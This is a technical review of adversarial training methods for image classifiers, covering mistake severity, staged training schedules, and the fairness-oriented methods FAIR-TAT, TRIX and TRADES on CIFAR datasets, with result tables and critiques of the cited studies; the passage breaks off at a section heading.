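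The study's results may also explain why the results on common corruptions are so mixed. Adversarial training with the $\ell_2$ budget lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images from 83.6% to 32.1% but raised it on silhouettes from 48.1% to 60.6%. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the spatial frequencies each distortion affects, meaning whether it alters fine detail or broad areas of the image. Whether one model makes milder mistakes than another could easily depend on the type of corruption in the same way.

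In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked directly at which class a robust model chooses. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet models confidently classified differently. For example, one model might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

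Each of the four models agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The two models in each comparison always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them and the four models' average must be 50%. A model whose answers matched people's could still have scored well above the others, but none did.

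The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with participants more often.

So robust models can confuse classes as different as an animal and a vehicle on pictures that people classify consistently. But Reznik and colleagues did not test standard-trained models, so they can't tell whether adversarial training made this better or worse. They describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which researchers made images that a robust and a non-robust model classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues' own pictures also lie far outside any perturbation budget around a real photograph, where adversarial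 training does not constrain a model's predictions.

These studies make it plausible that adversarial training worsens mistake severity, at least on unaltered images and with large budgets. None repeats the 2022 comparison of standard and untargeted training on CIFAR-100.

### The missing control

The staged model differs from the untargeted model in two ways, its targets and its final 100 epochs of standard training. The natural control is a model with 200 epochs of untargeted adversarial training followed by 100 epochs of standard training. The list of six does not include one:

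| Adversarial phase | No standard phase afterwards | Standard phase afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Standard model |
| Untargeted | Untargeted model | Missing |
| Targeted, close in meaning | Targeted models | Staged model |

If the missing model's mistakes were as mild as the staged model's, the targets would have contributed nothing, and the benefit would come from returning to unaltered images after any adversarial training. If its mistakes were clearly more severe, that would support the idea that the targets had aligned related classes. Training another model with random targets in the first phase would show whether the targets need to be close in meaning.

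The results from the six models can't distinguish between these possibilities. Targeted training alone brought no improvement, so the only evidence for alignment is the staged model. The second hypothesis could explain most of that model's result without the first, since restoring the non-robust features should bring it back to about the level of the standard model. The staged model did better than the standard one on heavily altered images, which suggests that something from the adversarial phase survived, but this could be a little leftover robustness rather than alignment between related classes.

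At 300 epochs, the staged model also trained for longer than the standard one. Longer training can change which mistakes a model makes even if nothing else differs. A simple check would be to train the standard model for 300 epochs too.

The severity score itself causes another problem, because it averages over a different set of images for each model. Under a moderate attack, a robust model gets mainly the difficult images wrong, such as a bear half hidden behind a tree. A less robust model gets these wrong too, along with many easy images, where the attack only has to push a clear photograph into a neighbouring class. Some invented counts for 1,000 attacked images show what can happen:

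| | More robust model | Less robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on difficult images (average distance 3) | 300 | 300 |
| Mistakes on easy images (average distance 1.5) | 200 | 700 |
| Average distance per mistake | 2.40 | 1.95 |
| Average distance per test image | 1.20 | 1.95 |

The less robust model gets every image wrong and still has the better severity score. This could partly explain the finding that untargeted training makes mistakes more severe under attack. It could also partly explain the staged model's lead over the untargeted one, since 100 epochs without attacks may have removed much of the staged model's robustness.

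It is less likely to explain the staged model's lead over the standard model. When the attack budget is so large that both models fail on nearly every image, their scores average over almost the same images. The comparison on unaltered images is also safer, because the adversarially trained model usually makes more mistakes there. If the extra mistakes are mostly mild, as Karthik and colleagues found for other methods, they should lower that model's severity score.

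Averaging over all test images, as Karthik and colleagues recommend, would help here too, as would comparing two models only on the images that both get wrong. Abreu and colleagues treat mild mistakes as an alternative to higher accuracy on altered images, but a user of the model would want to know about both.

### Semantic labels without an attack

The slight benefit of split labels raises the question of whether the attack is needed at all. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers without adversarial training, using labels that also encode how the classes are related. Their error rate on the 100 classes was about the same as with ordinary labels, but they less often confused classes from different broader groups, at every level of the class hierarchy that the researchers examined. Milder mistakes had therefore replaced some of the severe ones, as Abreu and colleagues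 had hoped.

With ordinary labels, the error rate in that study was 22.5% and the average severity was 2.36, which gives an average distance of 0.53 over all test images. The same calculation for the six models would show whether the staged model had a lower average distance over all test images or only a lower average severity per mistake. Training a network on unaltered images, with half the label on the true class and 10% on each of its five WordNet neighbours, would show how much the attack adds to the effect of the split label.

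Abreu, Vaska and Helus then dropped adversarial training. Their next experiment, in *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (2023), tested whether a model can learn relations between classes that don't look alike. They regrouped 25 CIFAR-100 classes from five superclasses so that each new group had one flower, one piece of furniture, one insect, one carnivore and one vehicle. One group was rose, couch, butterfly, lion and motorcycle.

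An image generator then blended each training photograph with the other classes in its new group, producing, for example, a butterfly with some features of a couch. This hybrid was labeled half "butterfly" and half "couch". The model therefore trained on visible mixtures that matched their labels, rather than on changes too small to notice. Training added a hybrid for either 25% or 50% of the ordinary images.

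On unaltered test images, training with hybrids made little difference to the kinds of mistakes the models made. Under PGD attacks, the models trained with hybrids made a larger share of their mistakes within the new groups than a standard model did, and a smaller share within the old, visually similar groups. They were also more accurate at every attack strength. Some of the gain could come from the extra training images, since no model was trained on hybrids of unrelated classes for comparison.

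Abreu and colleagues attribute the lack of difference on unaltered images to the difficulty of the images the model gets wrong. A model that is usually right fails mainly on odd photographs, where knowledge about typical lions or couches helps little. An attack makes it fail on ordinary photographs too, where the learned relations can show up in its mistakes. The same reasoning might apply to the staged model, whose advantage also appeared only on heavily altered images.

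The regrouping addressed a weakness in earlier methods. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled their tree of categories so that related classes no longer looked alike, their methods for making a model's mistakes milder worked less well. According to the 2023 paper, targeted adversarial training had the same weakness. This makes sense because an attacker who can make only small changes to an image of a lion can shift the model's prediction some way toward "tiger", but hardly at all toward "couch".

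The difference matters in practice because the most harmful mistakes are not always the most distant in WordNet. The 2022 paper gives the example of a household robot sent to fetch cough syrup. Prescription drugs are closer in meaning to cough syrup than apple juice is, but bringing the wrong drugs would do more harm than bringing juice. Training with targets from WordNet would treat the drugs as the better mistake.

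## Whether standard training should come first or last

The staged model of Abreu and colleagues ended with 100 epochs of standard training, but their comparison included no other model that isolates the effect of that phase. Experiments with other aims give a partial answer. Standard training at the end raises clean accuracy but usually reduces robustness somewhat. Standard training at the start mainly saves time, because the later adversarial phase still builds robustness. The main experiments behind these findings all used untargeted attacks.

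### Adversarial training first

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered photographs rather than defend against attacks. In a preliminary experiment, they trained two EfficientNets, the mid-sized B3 and the large B7, on ImageNet. They used only attacked images for the first 175 epochs, made with five-step PGD and a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, then only unaltered images for the remaining epochs. The paper doesn't say how many epochs remained. The attacks were untargeted, since the paper names no target class and the attacker in its formula maximises the loss on the true class.

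| Training | B3, clean accuracy | B7, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial only | 78.2% | – |
| Adversarial, then standard | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| Both together, shared normalisation | about 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Both together, separate normalisation | 81.8% | 85.2% |

B3 scored 3.3 points higher with a final standard phase than with adversarial training alone, regaining nearly all it had lost from the attacks. The staged schedule's results differed little from those of standard training, with B3 scoring 0.2 points lower and B7 0.3 points higher.

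Xie and colleagues explain the recovery by a distribution mismatch. Attacked images differ statistically from unaltered ones, so a network fitted to the first group works less well on the second, and the final phase refits it. They suspected that this phase also overwrites some of what the network had learned from the attacks. So they dropped the stages and trained on both kinds of image together, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each, much as Xie and Yuille had done for robustness. Each update has three steps:

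1. Attack a batch of unaltered images, running the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the unaltered batch with the main layers and on the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, most of which both batches share.

The auxiliary layers are discarded after training. For B7, separate normalisation layers beat shared ones by only 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but the advantage was larger on corrupted photographs. The relative error score on those was 59.4 after standard training, 56.0 with shared layers and 52.9 with separate layers.

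One measurement in the paper suggests a simpler explanation for the staged result. When the finished B3 network was run with its auxiliary normalisation layers, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.8% to 78.6%, close to the 78.2% of the network trained only on attacked images. All other weights were the same, so normalisation fitted to the wrong kind of image can cause a loss of this size. Much of the 3.3-point gain might therefore come from refitting the normalisation layers. Refitting only those layers in the adversarially trained network would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

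It gives no training times either. An adversarial epoch with a five-step attack requires about six times as many gradient computations as a standard epoch, and joint training requires about seven times as many. The staged schedule requires fewer because it uses no attacks after epoch 175.

### How much robustness survives

Xie and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy. The best measurement comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 for 110 epochs, then on unaltered images for 10. The learning rate started at 0.1 for adversarial training and 0.001 for the final phase.

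| Weights changed in the final phase | Unaltered images | 10-step PGD | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% | 73.56% |
| Layer least critical to robustness | 83.44% | 53.65% | 75.69% |
| Layer most critical to robustness | 83.36% | 52.48% | 75.42% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% | 75.16% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% | 75.48% |

Ten gentle epochs of standard training on all layers raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered robustness by 1.0 point. Tuning only the least critical layer apparently did not reduce robustness, but tuning the two least critical layers lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%. To measure how critical each layer was, Zhu and colleagues looked for the weight change in that layer, up to 10% of its norm, that most raised the loss on attacked images. The worst change lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points in one layer and by 53.03 in another.

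The way the final weights are chosen also partly explains the perfect preservation. After the final phase, they blend the new weights with the old ones and keep the most accurate blend that loses no more than 0.1 points of robustness. They don't make clear whether the other rows of the table include blending. If so, the unblended networks may have lost more than a point. Ten-step PGD is also a weak test, and AutoAttack might show a different loss.

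A longer or faster final phase of standard training should reduce robustness more. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network given only standard training scored 0.00% under 20-step PGD, which is the lower limit. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that as networks learned new datasets, robustness rose during the first steps, then fell as the networks fitted the new data more closely. It fell more slowly with methods that adjusted a few weights in or near the attention layers. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) found that networks easily lose earlier robustness when they learn new tasks. The data changed in the last two studies, so the absence of attacks during training may not explain the whole loss.

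Freezing most of the network helps, though researchers disagree about how much. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports no drop in robustness when only the final layers of CIFAR networks are trained on unaltered images. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining the last layer from scratch reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' last-layer loss of 0.9 points falls between these results, perhaps because they adjusted the existing layer gently instead of replacing it.

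None of these measurements covers close to the 100 standard epochs used in the semantic staged run. Adversarial training followed by standard training is therefore reasonable for someone who cares mainly about unaltered or mildly corrupted images. It makes sense as a defence only if the final standard phase is short and tests with a strong attack confirm that the model is still robust.

### Standard training first

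Putting standard training first began as a way to save computation. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, saved copies of a network throughout adversarial training and used the early copies to generate attacks on the finished network. The finished network classified these altered images almost as well as unaltered ones. Early attacks exploit weaknesses that the network soon loses as it trains, so computing them seemed wasteful.

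The delayed version replaced the early adversarial epochs with standard ones and switched to adversarial training once the training loss levelled off. All runs in the table used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the result for adversarial training throughout, then for the delayed version.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 86.8% → 87.9% | 48.5% → 49.7% | 14.7 → 7.8 hours |
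| WideResNet, early stopping | 87.1% → 87.9% | 49.2% → 53.6% | 10.9 → 4.1 hours |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% → 74.4% | 41.0% → 41.1% | 6.8 → 3.7 hours |
| ResNet-18 | 73.8% → 72.8% | 37.0% → 40.4% | 2.5 → 1.6 hours |

Robustness stayed about the same or improved in every row, with roughly half the computation. The two smaller networks lost about a point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but gained at least two points on CIFAR-100.

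Later work found similar savings. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), an adversarial epoch took 90 seconds and a standard one took 25. Making half of the epochs standard cut the total from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds without hurting performance. The paper's kernel describes how an update on one image changes the network's outputs on others. Early in training, the kernel converged to the same form under different training methods. It differed only in the last stage, which fits the idea that the early attacks matter little. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) combined delayed adversarial training with an approximate attack that needs less computation, and saved about 70% of the 563 minutes that full adversarial training took.

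Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, applied this order to unbalanced data, including a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has ten times as many images as its smallest. After 40 epochs of standard training, they switched to 60 adversarial epochs with a loss that emphasises weak classes. If $L_c$ is the average loss on class $c$, $\bar L$ the mean over all $C$ classes, and each term has the same weight, the loss is

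$$0.1\left[\bar L + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (L_c - \bar L)^2 + \sum_c \left(\frac{L_c}{\sum_j L_j}\right)^2\right].$$

Accuracy under PGD stayed near zero for the first 40 epochs, then climbed quickly and settled at about 0.36. Starting with standard training gave 7.19 points more clean accuracy and 1.04 points more accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over classes, than using the special loss and attacks from the start. However, the comparison changes both the attacks and the loss, because the first 40 epochs also use ordinary cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues note that the squared terms can make training unstable, so postponing them may account for part of the gain.

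They also overstate the saving in computation, at 39.2%, because their formula discounts the standard epochs twice. They estimate that an adversarial epoch takes 7.19 times as much computation as a standard one. A schedule of 40 standard and 60 adversarial epochs therefore needs (40 + 60 × 7.19)/(100 × 7.19), or 66%, of the usual computation, a saving of 34%.

### When to switch

Much of the same team tested the idea on balanced data in *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), training for 20 standard epochs and then 80 adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (36.23% and 36.21%). A standard epoch of ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds and an adversarial one 123.85, so the schedule took 16.9% less time than 100 adversarial epochs.

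The gain in clean accuracy is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives three different results for the fully adversarial baseline on CIFAR-10, ranging from 69.63% to 71.03%. The gain shrinks to 1.7 and 1.4 points in the other two comparisons. The paper's baselines are also weak. Its TRADES network scored 19.61% under AutoAttack, while Hou and colleagues reported 47.32% for TRADES.

Its most useful experiment varies the length of the standard phase within 100 epochs:

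| Standard epochs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 40.1% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

In *Ignition Phase*, the standard phase did harm once it took up 40% of the epochs. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the training times imply a switch after about 85 of 155 epochs, or 55%, with no loss of robustness. The learning rate may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues kept it at its initial value until epoch 100, and they found that switching after it dropped reduced both clean and robust accuracy. In *Ignition Phase*, the rate declined smoothly from the first epoch and had halved by epoch 50. A network that starts adversarial training at a low learning rate may change too slowly to adapt. If so, the switch should come while the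 rate is still high, whatever share of the epochs has passed. But a late switch also leaves fewer epochs for adversarial training, which could explain the harm too, and neither paper separates the two causes.

### An explanation from missing features

The standard phase can save time even if it teaches the network nothing lasting. MingWei Zhou and Xiaobing Pei argue in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* that it does teach the network something lasting, because adversarial training fails to learn some useful features.

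Suppose a model can recognise a cat by its face or its tail. Of the cat photographs, 60% show both, 20% only the face and 20% only the tail. Say the model learns the face first. In standard training, it then learns the tail as well, because it would otherwise misclassify the tail-only photographs. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is easy to attack, and relying on it makes the photographs that show both more vulnerable.

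Zhou and Pei illustrate this with numbers. Each learned feature that is visible adds 1 to the score for cat. The attacker can add 0.9 to a rival class's score through the face and 2.4 through the newly learned tail. On photographs with both features, learning the tail lowers the probability of cat under attack from 0.52 to 0.21. On tail-only photographs, it raises the probability from 0, by assumption, to 0.20. The average changes by 0.6 × (−0.31) + 0.2 × 0.20, or about −0.15, so adversarial training has no incentive to learn the tail. (The paper misprints the attacker's combined effect as 2.9 instead of 3.3, which understates the loss.)

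Their remedy is to start adversarial training from a standard-trained network and use its softened predictions as labels. On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 83.45% clean accuracy and 56.80% under PGD. Without the standard-trained starting point, both figures were about one percentage point lower, at 82.50% and 55.72%.

The explanation also fits the experiments that ended with standard training, where networks gained clean accuracy and, in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, lost a little robustness. It fits the other experiments that began with standard training less well. Two of Gupta and colleagues' three CIFAR-10 networks lost clean accuracy, and in *Ignition Phase* the networks with the longest standard phases, which had the most time to learn extra features, had the lowest clean accuracy.

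The argument also has a gap, because adversarial training might discard the tail feature even after an earlier phase has learned it, if relying on it raises the loss under attack. The model keeps the feature only if training first makes it harder to attack. For instance, if the attacker could add only 0.9 through the tail, the probability of cat on photographs with both features would rise to 0.55, and the tail would be worth keeping. Zhou and Pei assume that training makes the feature harder to attack in this way, but their accuracy figures can't show it.

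### Adding a target

Gupta and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Zhou and Pei, and both teams led by Wang all describe training with attacks that raise the loss on the true class. Their results would need testing on targeted schedules, because the target could change what each phase does.

A standard phase at the start might help targeted training more than untargeted training. Abreu and colleagues found that targeted attacks with a small budget rarely succeeded early in training, so those epochs may be even less useful than early untargeted ones. After standard training, Li and Li's targeted attacks succeeded more than half the time. Starting with a standard phase could therefore let targeted attacks succeed from the first adversarial epoch. It would also affect any rule that picks the most confusing class as the target, because the model would already have learned which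 classes resemble each other.

When standard training comes last, we don't yet know whether the target class's effect on particular confusions fades faster or more slowly than overall robustness. Robust accuracy could drop by only one point while the rate at which the model mistakes cats for dogs changes substantially. Comparing the confusion matrices from the end of the adversarial phase and the end of the standard phase would answer this question, but these studies report accuracy and not which wrong classes the networks chose.

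## Targeting the classes a model predicts too often

A classifier may mislabel images from many classes as the same few classes, which concentrates its errors in a few columns of its confusion matrix. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) aims its training attacks at those few classes to make the model fairer, meaning that its accuracy varies less from class to class on both unaltered and attacked images.

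Their method raises accuracy on the worst class, but their supplementary experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from giving the attacker a target, whichever class that is. Their next method, TRIX, goes back to untargeted attacks for the weakest classes.

### The class false-positive score

The class false-positive score measures how often a model predicts a class wrongly. If $M_{ck}$ is the number of images of class $c$ that the model assigns to class $k$, the score of class $k$ is its column total without the diagonal:

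$$F_k = \sum_{c \ne k} M_{ck}.$$

Here is an invented confusion matrix with 100 images per class:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted bird | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Dog | 25 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Bird | 20 | 10 | 65 | 5 |
| Truck | 3 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| **False-positive score** | 48 | 42 | 30 | 15 |

The attacker picks its target at random from the classes other than the true one, with probability proportional to these scores. For an image of a cat, the target is dog 48% of the time, bird 34% and truck 17%. For an image of a truck, it is cat 40% of the time, dog 35% and bird 25%.

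But this model mistakes trucks for birds more often than for cats or dogs. The score adds up errors from all classes, so it doesn't show which pairs the model confuses. This makes it a less precise guide than Wang and Zhang's rule, which finds the most confusing class for each image.

### The training loop

For each training image with true class $y$, FAIR-TAT works as follows:

1. Draw a target $t$ in proportion to the false-positive scores.
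2. Run PGD toward $t$, within a budget $\epsilon_y$ that depends on the true class.
3. Train the model on the altered image with its correct label, $y$.
4. As training proceeds, update the scores and the class budgets.

The budget rule comes from CFA, a 2023 method that uses untargeted attacks. If $r_k$ is the model's current robust accuracy on class $k$, then

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + r_k)\,\epsilon.$$

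With a base budget of 8/255, if $\lambda_1$ were 0.5, a class with 70% robust accuracy would get a budget of 9.6/255 and a class with 20% would get 5.6/255. Hard classes therefore face smaller changes than easy ones. The rule also partly makes up for the weakness of targeted attacks, because robust accuracy usually stays higher when training uses them, and this raises the budgets. FAIR-TAT's budgets did end up larger than CFA's.

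The paper's formula for the attack has a sign error. It adds the gradient of the loss on the target, which would push the image away from the target class. The paper's algorithm correctly minimises that loss, so the plus sign in the formula should be a minus.

### How the boundaries should move

Medi and colleagues explain the method in terms of the boundaries between classes. Suppose an attack pushes a photograph of a dog across the boundary into the region where the model predicts "cat". Training on that image with the label "dog" moves the boundary back toward the cats. If attacks on many classes target "cat", its region shrinks from several sides, and the model should wrongly predict "cat" less often.

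The same movement could lower accuracy on real cats, because some of them lie near the boundary. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the more often a model mistook attacked CIFAR-10 images for a given class, the lower its robust accuracy on that class tended to be. Targeting the most over-predicted class may therefore protect neighbouring classes while harming the class that most needs help. Tian and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off between cats and dogs when they weakened the robust training of one of the two.

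### Results on CIFAR-10

Medi and colleagues compared FAIR-TAT with ordinary, untargeted adversarial training on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18.

| Measure | Untargeted training | FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| Worst-class clean accuracy | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack | 15.4% | 18.7% |

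The model gains clean accuracy, especially on its worst class, and loses about a point of average robustness. The worst-class gain is less certain than the table suggests. In the *Supplementary Material* (2025) to the paper, Medi, Jung and Keuper report that worst-class clean accuracy rises from 66.8% to 71.3% on average over five training runs, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 6.4, with a spread of more than two points between runs.

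Worst-class robustness also depends on the test. Under PGD, the five-run averages are almost the same, at 19.6% and 19.7%. AutoAttack finds many more errors than PGD on the untargeted model's worst class but few more on FAIR-TAT's, which accounts for the 3.3-point gap. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so its result should count for more. The gap was larger, at 5.5 points, when both models used CFA's weight averaging, which combines the weights from different points in training in a way meant to favour fairness. Untargeted training then scored 19.3% and FAIR-TAT 24.8%.

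The supplement also reports accuracy on 18 common corruptions, which averages 76.1% for FAIR-TAT and 74.5% for untargeted training. This gain is slightly smaller than the gain on unaltered images. FAIR-TAT's apparent doubling of accuracy on low-contrast images, from 42.7% to 83.4%, is almost certainly a labelling error. The two tables list the corruptions in different orders, but the results line up closely row by row if we ignore the names.

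### The target or the budgets?

FAIR-TAT differs from ordinary adversarial training in three ways. Its attacks aim at a target class, it uses a rule to choose that target, and it sets a separate budget for each class. Two sets of runs in the supplement help separate the effects of these differences. The uniform rule picks each wrong class with equal probability.

| Training attack | Budgets | Clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | PGD accuracy | Worst class, PGD |
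|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Equal | 84.0% | 66.4% | 45.6% | 16.9% |
| Uniform target | Equal | 87.3% | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.0% |
| False-positive target | Equal | 87.3% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 17.7% |
| Uniform target | Class-specific | 85.0% | 70.9% | 46.2% | 18.4% |
| False-positive target | Class-specific | 85.5% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 19.7% |

With equal budgets, switching from untargeted attacks to uniform targets raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and worst-class clean accuracy by 7.4, but lowered robust accuracy by 2.0. Targeting over-predicted classes gave no further improvement. Both worst-class accuracies were slightly lower than with uniform targets, as expected from the argument about shrinking regions, but the differences are well within the variation between runs.

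Class-specific budgets traded some clean accuracy for robustness. With these budgets, the false-positive rule beat the uniform rule on all four measures, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Medi and colleagues conclude that the rule and the budgets work best together. The methods ranked in the same order with two kinds of weight averaging. This is mildly encouraging, but the averaged models may come from the same training runs, in which case they are not independent evidence.

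Neither set of runs includes untargeted attacks with class-specific budgets, so we can't tell from them what the budgets would achieve without a target. Comparisons with the supplement's other tables are also risky, because ordinary adversarial training scores 45.6% under PGD here and 48.2% in the main five-run comparison. That 2.6-point gap is larger than any effect of the target on robustness.

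A simpler explanation for the gain in clean accuracy is that random targets weaken the training attack. An untargeted attack with a smaller budget might produce the same gain, but Medi and colleagues don't report such a run. TRADES has an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, so experiments with it give some idea of what weaker training can achieve.

### TRADES, and what happens when the two are combined

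Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some images are misclassified before any attack. Others are classified correctly but lie so close to a boundary that a permitted change can carry them across it. The robust error is the sum of the two:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{error on unaltered images} + \text{boundary error}.$$

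Their example shows that the two parts can conflict. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class switches after every interval of length $\epsilon$, which is also the farthest an attacker can move a point. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

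TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before and after the attack. Minimizing it during training pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. The attacker makes this divergence as large as possible, which doesn't require a label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness. When Sun and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 6 to 1, clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.2% and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.6% to 48.3%.

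Lowering $\beta$ also raised worst-class clean accuracy from 63.7% to 72.2%, similar to the gain from targeted attacks. But worst-class accuracy under PGD fell from 26.2% to 20.3%, which did not happen in the FAIR-TAT experiments. Weaker training could therefore explain FAIR-TAT's effect on clean accuracy, but probably not its higher worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack.

FAIR-TAT can be added to TRADES by replacing the attacker and keeping the divergence penalty. The *Supplementary Material* gives these averages over five runs:

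| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | TRADES with FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Worst-class clean accuracy | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 52.9% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack | 18.7% | 20.8% |

The worst class still gains two to three points, but overall clean accuracy no longer rises. It isn't clear why. There may be less accuracy to recover because TRADES already trains on unaltered images, or the larger class budgets may cancel the effect of the weaker attack.

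The results also varied with other starting points. With friendly adversarial training, which uses attacks that only just succeed, FAIR-TAT raised worst-class clean accuracy from 69.3% to 77.2%, close to the 79.4% of a model with standard training. With XCiT-S12, a transformer image model, FAIR-TAT raised clean accuracy from 89.6% to 92.7% but worst-class clean accuracy by only half a point.

### TRIX: targets for strong classes only

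In *TRIX*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) trained one network with ordinary TRADES and another with a version that used targeted attacks on every class. The two networks had similar overall clean accuracy. The one trained with targeted attacks did slightly better on strong classes such as car, plane and truck, but worse on weak ones such as cat and dog, both with and without an attack.

TRIX trains strong classes against targeted attacks with random targets and weak classes against untargeted attacks. It is based on the conclusion that strong classes need only weak attacks, because their features are distinctive and the model soon stops relying on fragile ones. Weak classes overlap with several others, so they need an attack that can push an image toward any of them.

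To tell the two groups apart, TRIX averages the model's predicted probabilities over all images of each class. Write $S_{cj}$ for the average probability that images of class $c$ receive for class $j$. The weight of class $c$ is

$$w_c = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne c} \begin{cases} S_{cj}\,S_{jj} & \text{if } S_{cc} < S_{jj}, \\ -S_{jc}\,S_{cc} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In every pair of classes, the one with the less confident predictions gains weight, and the other loses the same amount. An invented example with $\lambda = 1$ gives:

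| True class | Average for cat | Average for dog | Average for truck | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Truck | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Classes with above-average weight get untargeted attacks, and here cat is the only one. Dog loses so much weight to cat that it ends up with the lowest weight, although the model recognises dogs less reliably than trucks. The rule can therefore treat a fairly weak class as a strong one if its neighbour is even weaker.

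For the first 70 of 110 epochs, TRIX uses the weights only to choose the type of attack. It then recomputes them from attacked images and also uses them to scale each class's loss and budget. With a base budget of 8/255, the weights in the example would give cats 10.6/255 and dogs 6.6/255. FAIR-TAT does the reverse and gives weak classes the smaller budgets.

Medi and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-18, each combined with TRADES. DAFA (2024), the method most similar to TRIX, adjusts losses and budgets in much the same way but uses only untargeted attacks.

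| CIFAR-10 method | Clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.2% | 66.2% | 49.7% | 23.1% |
| FAIR-TAT | 79.5% | 68.0% | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| DAFA | 81.9% | 67.9% | 49.5% | 30.2% |
| TRIX | 82.7% | 70.0% | 49.1% | 32.7% |

TRIX raised worst-class robustness by 9.5 points over TRADES and lost less than a point on average. Its lead over DAFA was 2.5 points here but only 0.7 on PreActResNet-18, which is less than the variation between runs.

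On CIFAR-100, FAIR-TAT lowered clean accuracy from 58.1% to 56.5%, worst-class clean accuracy from 17.2% to 16.0%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.6% to 23.7%. TRIX reached 58.9%, 19.9% and 25.4% on the same three measures. Worst-class robust accuracy was 1.5% for TRADES, 1.7% for FAIR-TAT and 2.9% for TRIX. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so the largest gap in worst-class robust accuracy is between one and two images.

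### How much of TRIX's gain comes from mixing attacks

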